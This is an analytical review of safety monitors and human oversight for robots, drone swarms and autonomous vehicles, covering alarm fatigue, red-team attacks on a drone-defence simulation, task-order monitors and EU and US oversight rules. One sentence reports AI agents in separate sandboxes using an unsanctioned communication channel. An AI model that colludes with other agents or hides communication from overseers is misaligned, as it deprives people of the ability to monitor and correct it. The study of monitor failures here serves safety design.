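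Engineers seem reluctant to let a monitor overrule a person. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* requires that the operator be able to override the automation and that the override itself be safe. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) asked 34 people how their systems handled errors and violations. Notifying the operator accounted for 30%, handing control to the operator for 20%, and taking control away from the operator for only 3%. A design that gives a rules engine a veto and a person an override, as Grosvenor and colleagues' does, still has to specify which takes precedence when they conflict.

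Under the most common arrangement in that survey, the operator has to notice the notification and believe it.

### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Suppose one check in 10,000 involves a real hazard, and the monitor detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless checks. In a million checks, it catches 99 of the 100 hazards and raises a false alarm in 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless checks, or about 100 false alarms for each true one.

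If the monitor checked once a second, the alarm would sound roughly every 100 seconds, while a real hazard would occur about once every 2.8 hours. An operator with 20 such machines would hear an alarm every five seconds.

Even a monitor that caught every hazard would give about 100 false alarms for each true one, because almost all the alarms come from harmless checks. Requiring two sensors to agree lowers the ratio to about one to one if their false alarms are independent, because both are then wrong in only 0.01% of harmless checks. If the same glare triggers false alarms in both sensors, this improvement largely disappears. The pair also misses 2% of hazards, compared with 1% for a single sensor.

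Hospital staff sometimes ignore or silence alarms like these. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites figures that 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid, and that computer-security teams receive 4,484 alerts a day and consider 83% of them false. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review, found that staff come to mistrust alarms, respond late, turn down the volume or switch them off. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

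Those are self-reports, but observation gives similar results. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* recorded how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms before and after receiving a manual on handling them. Before, 61% of responses were ineffective, meaning that the nurse silenced, delayed, ignored or deactivated the alarm without looking into the cause. Afterwards, 53% were ineffective, so the manual helped a little.

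People don't neglect all alarms equally, though. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish hospitals, two of which averaged one every 30 seconds. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132. Johansson and colleagues estimated that 48 extra alarms an hour would add about 10 seconds to the response to a low-severity alarm and less than half a second to the response to a high-severity one. This is evidence against the idea that frequent alarms make people ignore all of them, although confirming an alarm is not the same as dealing with the patient.

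For robots, this suggests grading the alarms and keeping the highest grade rare. A drone interface in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) shows a silent yellow warning as a score approaches its threshold, sounds one chime when the score crosses it, and flashes if the score stays high for more than 10 seconds. Grading works only if most false alarms fall in the lower grades. Otherwise it is better for the monitor to take a mild action by itself, such as slowing the machine, without alerting the operator.

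### Every drone obeys its rules

In a swarm, engineers can put a monitor on each machine, between neighbours or over the whole group. A monitor on one drone can check that drone's speed, battery and distance to whatever is in front of it, and it keeps working when the radio fails. Neighbours that exchange positions can detect that they are about to collide, even if neither has the other in view. Only a monitor with data from every drone can check a condition on the whole group, but it depends on the radio links and reacts more slowly.

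Suppose ten drones watch a fence, and each must fly home when its battery falls to 20%. All ten took off together with batteries that last 30 minutes, so after 24 minutes they all turn for home and leave the fence unwatched. Each drone's own monitor detects no violation, since the drone is obeying the battery rule. The monitors between neighbours detect none either, since the drones keep their distance all the way back. A group monitor with the rule "at least six drones on station" would have sent some of them home early to recharge.

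A failure to coordinate the group can also cause a crash. The two drones that collided in Borghoff and colleagues' simulation had received the same job by mistake. Their system renewed a mission each time the sensors reconfirmed the intruder, but the software that assigned drones treated each renewal as a new mission and gave it to the nearest drone. The nearest drone kept changing as the intruder moved, so both drones ended up flying to the same point. The researchers fixed the fault with a group rule that assigned each target once. They also concluded that the hardware version must sense in all directions, because the monitors' forward-facing beams had missed the danger.

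Groups of software agents can fail in a similar way. The AI evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned communication channel (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Guarded Swarms

The system in those simulations, Guarded Swarms, combines checks on the group with a monitor on each vehicle. Two drones and a ground vehicle guard a stretch of coast against hostile drones. Software sends them out only if radar and radio sensors agree, a camera confirms the target within three seconds, and a human supervisor authorises a response to that target.

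The last check in the design uses analogue circuits instead of software. Each vehicle's circuits compare its tilt, thrust, power and distance from obstacles with fixed limits, and any one circuit can block a command. The circuits share no data with the mission software, so someone who breaks into the network cannot reprogram them. They are also designed to react in microseconds, whereas the simulated version took 100 to 190 milliseconds to respond to an obstacle.

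Borghoff and colleagues tested the group checks with sensors that disagreed, a camera confirmation that came too late, and a supervisor who refused. None of the 60 runs produced a mission. They also attacked the system in four ways, one of which was the corrupted flight software. Two of the others targeted the missions:

- They inserted a forged mission after the point where the supervisor authorises it. The software accepted it and sent a drone towards a building, but the drone's monitor stopped it about 6 metres away in every run.
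- They forged the sensor reports of a target that did not exist. The software confirmed the threat every time, and only the supervisor's refusal prevented a mission.

The vehicle's monitor was useless against the forged sensor reports, because flying to an empty patch of sky breaks no physical limit. The supervisor is not a strong defence either. A script made the supervisor's decisions in these tests, and a real person who saw the same convincing forgery might well approve.

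The evidence for analogue circuits is still indirect, because the simulation tested their logic but not their physical independence. The swarm was also very small, with only three vehicles. Each attack was run only about ten times, so a perfect score is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

### A monitor for the order of tasks

Chen and colleagues' system for emergencies at a chemical plant combines a language model with temporal logic. Its group monitor checks whether the swarm is doing things in a permitted order and whether the mission can still succeed.

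The software turns each mission into a graph in which points are stages of progress and lines are tasks. Each time the robots finish a task, the monitor works out which stages the mission could now be in and counts the remaining steps. If the mission is to rescue an injured person, then put out a fire, then repair a leaking tank, the count starts at 3 and falls by one with each task. If a robot puts out the fire first, the graph has no line for that, so no route to the end remains and the monitor can report that the mission has failed its specification. A second mechanism makes a robot wait for tasks that must come first, and makes robots start together when a task requires it.

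The operator can see all this on a screen. A timetable of the same mission shows what each robot is doing, but not whether the sequence so far has broken a rule or whether the robots can still complete the mission within the rules.

In the main simulation, the swarm met every constraint on order and timing across 41 tasks and 155 subtasks. In the trial with real robots, it completed all eight tasks. Both results are for the whole system. Chen and colleagues removed several other components one at a time to measure their contributions, but they did not remove the monitor. Since the planner already avoids forbidden sequences, the monitor may have had few violations to detect.

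The group monitor also checks only what the robots report. If a robot reports that a fire is out while it is still burning, the count still falls by one. The system also assumes uninterrupted communication, which is optimistic in a burning chemical plant. When a drone loses its link, the group monitor has no information about it, and only the onboard monitor can stop it from hitting something.

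## Whether a safety monitor can count as human oversight

When a drone loses its radio link and its onboard monitor stops it before it hits a wall, no person is involved at that moment, although people chose the monitor's limits, perhaps months earlier. This counts as human oversight only if setting limits beforehand is enough, without a person acting at the time.

### What three rules require

A rule about oversight can require that a person fill a particular role, that someone be able to step in even if they never do, or that harm stay low enough by whatever means. A safety monitor might satisfy the third kind of rule by itself.

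Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mainly requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. It does not require anyone to watch all the time. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a good accident record does not excuse a provider from the other requirements.

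Only one paragraph makes people a "gate" in Baum and Laux's sense. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes close to describing a safety monitor. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The same sentence calls for people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. A monitor can therefore be one of the oversight measures, but it cannot replace the people.

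The January 2023 version of the US defence directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where and for how long a weapon may operate, and a monitor could enforce those limits.

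Germany's remote-driving ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial, allows a car to have nobody at the wheel but requires a person to drive it from a control station. If the connection fails, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

| Rule | What it mainly requires | What a monitor can do under it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | A capability, and people assigned to use it | Serve as one of several measures |
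| US directive | A capability | Enforce limits that a commander has set |
| German ordinance | A person who drives | Provide the fallback when the connection fails |

### What changed in 2026

The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so late standards will not delay them further. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if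 their design changes significantly.

Another change matters more for robots. The regulation moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly, so Article 14 will not apply directly to an industrial robot arm. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection was moved, not dropped, which will be true only if the Commission's wording is as demanding as the original. Cars and aircraft were already in this group. For AI safety components in aviation, rule-makers must take the high-risk requirements into account, which is a weaker duty than applying them.

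The regulation also clarified that the term "safety component" covers any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which describes a safety monitor well. A learned monitor could therefore be a high-risk AI system itself if the product it protects needs an outside safety assessment. The law would then treat the monitor as something for people to oversee. This would not apply to a monitor made of fixed analogue circuits, because it is not an AI system.

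According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines make clear that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define what makes human control real and not merely formal. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of teams of people and drone swarms in disaster response, explains them roughly as follows:

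- Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. If the reasons or the facts change, the behaviour changes too.
- Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and the moral significance of its effects, and accepts responsibility for it. Longo allows an institution to fill this role.

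The conditions are adapted from an older theory, under which people are responsible for their actions if they act in a way that is sensitive to reasons and that they accept as their own.

Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls. The monitor that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot arguably met both. It tracked the position of the ground and the reasons its designers had ranked, including the pilots' wish that it not interfere. Its engineers understood the manoeuvre and could answer for it. When the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin, a person had answered a query from the car, but the car's behaviour no longer tracked the flashing lights or the reason for stopping. Having a person involved during operation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control in this sense.

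The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. In the case of the storeroom strip and the first-aid kit, the monitor could track the manager's reason for the ban or the operator's reason for crossing. Someone has to decide in advance which takes priority, or how the operator can get the ban lifted.

Longo concludes that control depends on conditions such as what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether operators can challenge and override the system, and how the organisation reviews their decisions. Having "a human in the loop" does not by itself establish control. People need not direct every drone, but they should control the mission's purpose and boundaries and any morally significant classification. For example, a swarm might search a flooded town by itself while people decide whom to rescue first.

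This is a review, so it does not test whether these conditions reduce harm. One experiment it cites, by van den Bosch and co-workers, compared ways of dividing medical triage (deciding whom to treat first) between people and an AI. People stayed more engaged and followed ethical rules more closely when the AI gave advice or took on delegated tasks than when it did the triage autonomously. This result supports keeping people involved in moral decisions that allow some time for thought, but it doesn't show that they should be involved in emergency braking.

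### A task layer and an oversight layer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a more practical framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. (Baum and Laux are among its authors.) It separates the work that an AI system does or assists, called the task layer, from the work of overseeing it. Each layer has four parts. For the robot arm at the cluttered shelf, they might be:

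| Part | Task layer | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fetch the right bottle | Prevent injuries and breakages |
| Technology | The automated controller and the arm | The safety monitor, alarms and logs |
| People | Whoever requests the bottle | The operator who watches the arm, and a safety engineer |
| Organisation | Storeroom rules and working hours | Who may change the limits, and who reviews the logs |

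Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity, so an oversight layer must include people, although the task layer need not. Technology is optional in the oversight layer. Under this definition, a safety monitor alone does not count as human oversight, even if it prevents many accidents.

But oversight need not happen while the arm is moving. The framework distinguishes three kinds:

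- Real-time oversight corrects or stops individual actions. The operator might halt a bad grasp.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system. The safety engineer might notice that most breakages involve tall bottles and lower the speed limit for them.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might take the arm out of use until someone has retrained its software.

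A monitor can do much of the real-time work, while people do the rest. Although Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a human activity, they accept that real-time human oversight may be impossible for groups of interacting AI systems, which might instead need guardrails built in before deployment.

They tried a template based on the framework in four areas, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In hiring, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The template therefore seems useful for finding gaps in a plan. However, they define effectiveness by how far oversight reduces harm, and they did not measure that.

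### The argument for delegating oversight

Together, these ideas support an argument that a monitor can carry out human oversight on people's behalf:

1. People decide in advance what the machine must not do.
2. The monitor enforces those limits faster and more consistently than a person could.
3. Someone who set or approved the limits understands them and answers for their effects.
4. People control a machine when their decisions govern what it does, even if they are not acting at that moment.
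5. A monitor can therefore carry human oversight.

A limit can express a moral judgement as well as a physical constraint. Longo describes a drone system that sorts casualties by urgency. Its designers considered it unethical to declare someone dead from a distance, so the system puts people it would otherwise declare dead in a separate "violet" category. The system applies this rule itself, so operators don't have to remember it during a disaster.

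The speed claim is the easiest to accept, because people cannot act within milliseconds or stay attentive for long while watching for rare events. The other premises need more testing.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

People can set limits only for harms they have foreseen, but a simple physical limit often protects against those harms even when the cause is unexpected. For example, a robot that always moves slowly enough to stop before it reaches a person won't run into them, whether they are a worker, a burglar or a lost child.

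This does not work for a new kind of harm. A collision monitor will let a robot deliver a leaking bottle to a room with an open flame, because the robot doesn't hit anything. The people who set the limits also can't anticipate every good reason for breaking them, as with the first-aid kit.

A defender of delegation can reply that people can still revise the limits, and that an operator can have the power to override some of them. This is a good reply, but it means that setting limits is not enough, because someone must still notice that a limit no longer fits, have the authority to change it, and do so in time. A phone call might be enough for a robot in a storeroom, but a car beside a school bus would need the change within seconds, so its limit should be cautious and the car should wait.

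### Limits that nobody understands

A limit can also outlive the reasoning behind it. The limit of 1.2 metres a second for the robot on the storeroom strip, for example, let it stop within the 1 metre at which it reliably detects people. Suppose that two years later the engineer who set the limit has left, and the storeroom fits a heavier arm that halves the braking to 0.5 metres per second squared. With the same reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance is now

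0.2 × 1.2 + 1.2² / (2 × 0.5) = 1.68 metres

so the robot would hit a person standing 1 metre away at about 0.8 metres a second. The monitor still enforces the limit perfectly. The name on the approval form is still there too, but nobody who works in the storeroom knows that the limit depended on the brakes. The tracing condition has failed, although the paperwork looks complete.

This failure is easy to prevent if the engineer records the calculation along with the limit and any change to the machine triggers a new calculation. Learned monitors are harder because an engineer can report that a vision-language model's danger score caught 90% of dangerous paths in a test, but usually cannot explain why a particular scene passed.

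How much understanding tracing requires is debatable. Longo requires an understanding of the system's capabilities, its possible effects and one's own role in producing them. This may not include understanding every calculation inside the system. Doctors responsibly prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have measured their effects. The same standard seems reasonable for a learned monitor, but meeting it requires error rates measured in conditions like those in which the machine will work. Without these figures, nobody understands the limit well enough to answer for it.

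### The operator as nominal culprit

Even when engineers and managers set the limits, blame may fall on whoever was nearest. Elish (2019) called this position the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

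Longo shows how record-keeping can produce the same result. In one study that measured heart rate from drones, the average error was 14.3 beats a minute, and the method failed in a third of recordings. An interface might reduce this uncertainty to a category and a confidence score, which the operator approves. If the log records only the approval, an investigator will later find a record of a human decision but no record of what the operator couldn't see.

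A safety monitor can make this worse. Suppose a storeroom monitor gives a hundred false alarms for every true one, and the operator dismisses the true one. The log will show "alarm dismissed by operator", although whoever set the alarm threshold made such a mistake almost inevitable. Sterz and co-workers, whom Longo cites, hold that effective overseers need the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and suitable intentions. This operator had the power but lacked the information to tell the true alarm from the false ones.

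The opposite can also happen, with nobody answering for the harm at all. Longo distinguishes four such responsibility gaps, following Santoni de Sio and Mecacci:

- Nobody can fairly be blamed.
- Nobody can explain the decision to others.
- Public bodies give citizens no explanation.
- Nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

A rule-based monitor should help with explanations, because an engineer can show what it measured and which limit it applied. But it may worsen the last gap, because the operator relies on a monitor whose designers are relying on the operator.

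Longo suggests listing who is responsible for what. In Longo's example, engineers must display uncertainty faithfully, operators decide when to intervene, mission commanders set the objectives and the acceptable risk, and the organisation provides training and procedures. A team that uses safety monitors should add to this list whoever turns the acceptable risk into numerical limits. The log should also record the version of each limit and what the operator could see at the time.

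Responsibility traces back to the right people only if an organisation arranges this before anything goes wrong, when it has little reason to protect itself. If it does, and if people understand the limits and keep them up to date, it is fair to describe the monitor as carrying out part of their oversight. Otherwise the monitor may still be a good safety device, but calling it human oversight would be misleading.

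### When a required person gives false assurance

One response to these problems is to insist on a person who watches and can intervene. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this can do harm as well. Green examined 41 policies and reasoned roughly like this:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do this.
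3. The requirement nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe.
4. Governments can therefore adopt faulty algorithms and shift responsibility for the results to frontline staff.

Green proposes moving the burden of proof to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case.

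Green's study examines policies for government decisions, where an official may have minutes or days to consider a recommendation. Green's argument should apply at least as strongly to a person who has two seconds to stop a car. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

Supporters of a human requirement can reasonably reply that people sometimes do catch errors. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment corrected most of the robot arm's mistakes, though they knew to expect them. A person may also notice a harm that no monitor was built to detect, such as the open flame near the leaking bottle. Removing the person because oversight often fails would also remove the chance of catching such errors and harms. Green's argument, however, allows for keeping the person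 if there is evidence that the person helps.

A company's claim that its system has a safety monitor is no better evidence of effective oversight than a claim that it has a human overseer. Borghoff and colleagues' first design would have been called a safety monitor, even though corrupted software could ignore the veto.

Testing the monitor and the operator together would be more informative than requiring either. Suppose a company stages 200 faults in a simulator, and the monitor stops 180. The operator's value depends on how many of the remaining 20 they catch under realistic workload, without knowing when a fault is coming. An operator who catches 15 is a valuable safeguard, but one who catches only 1 adds little protection and mainly serves to take the blame.
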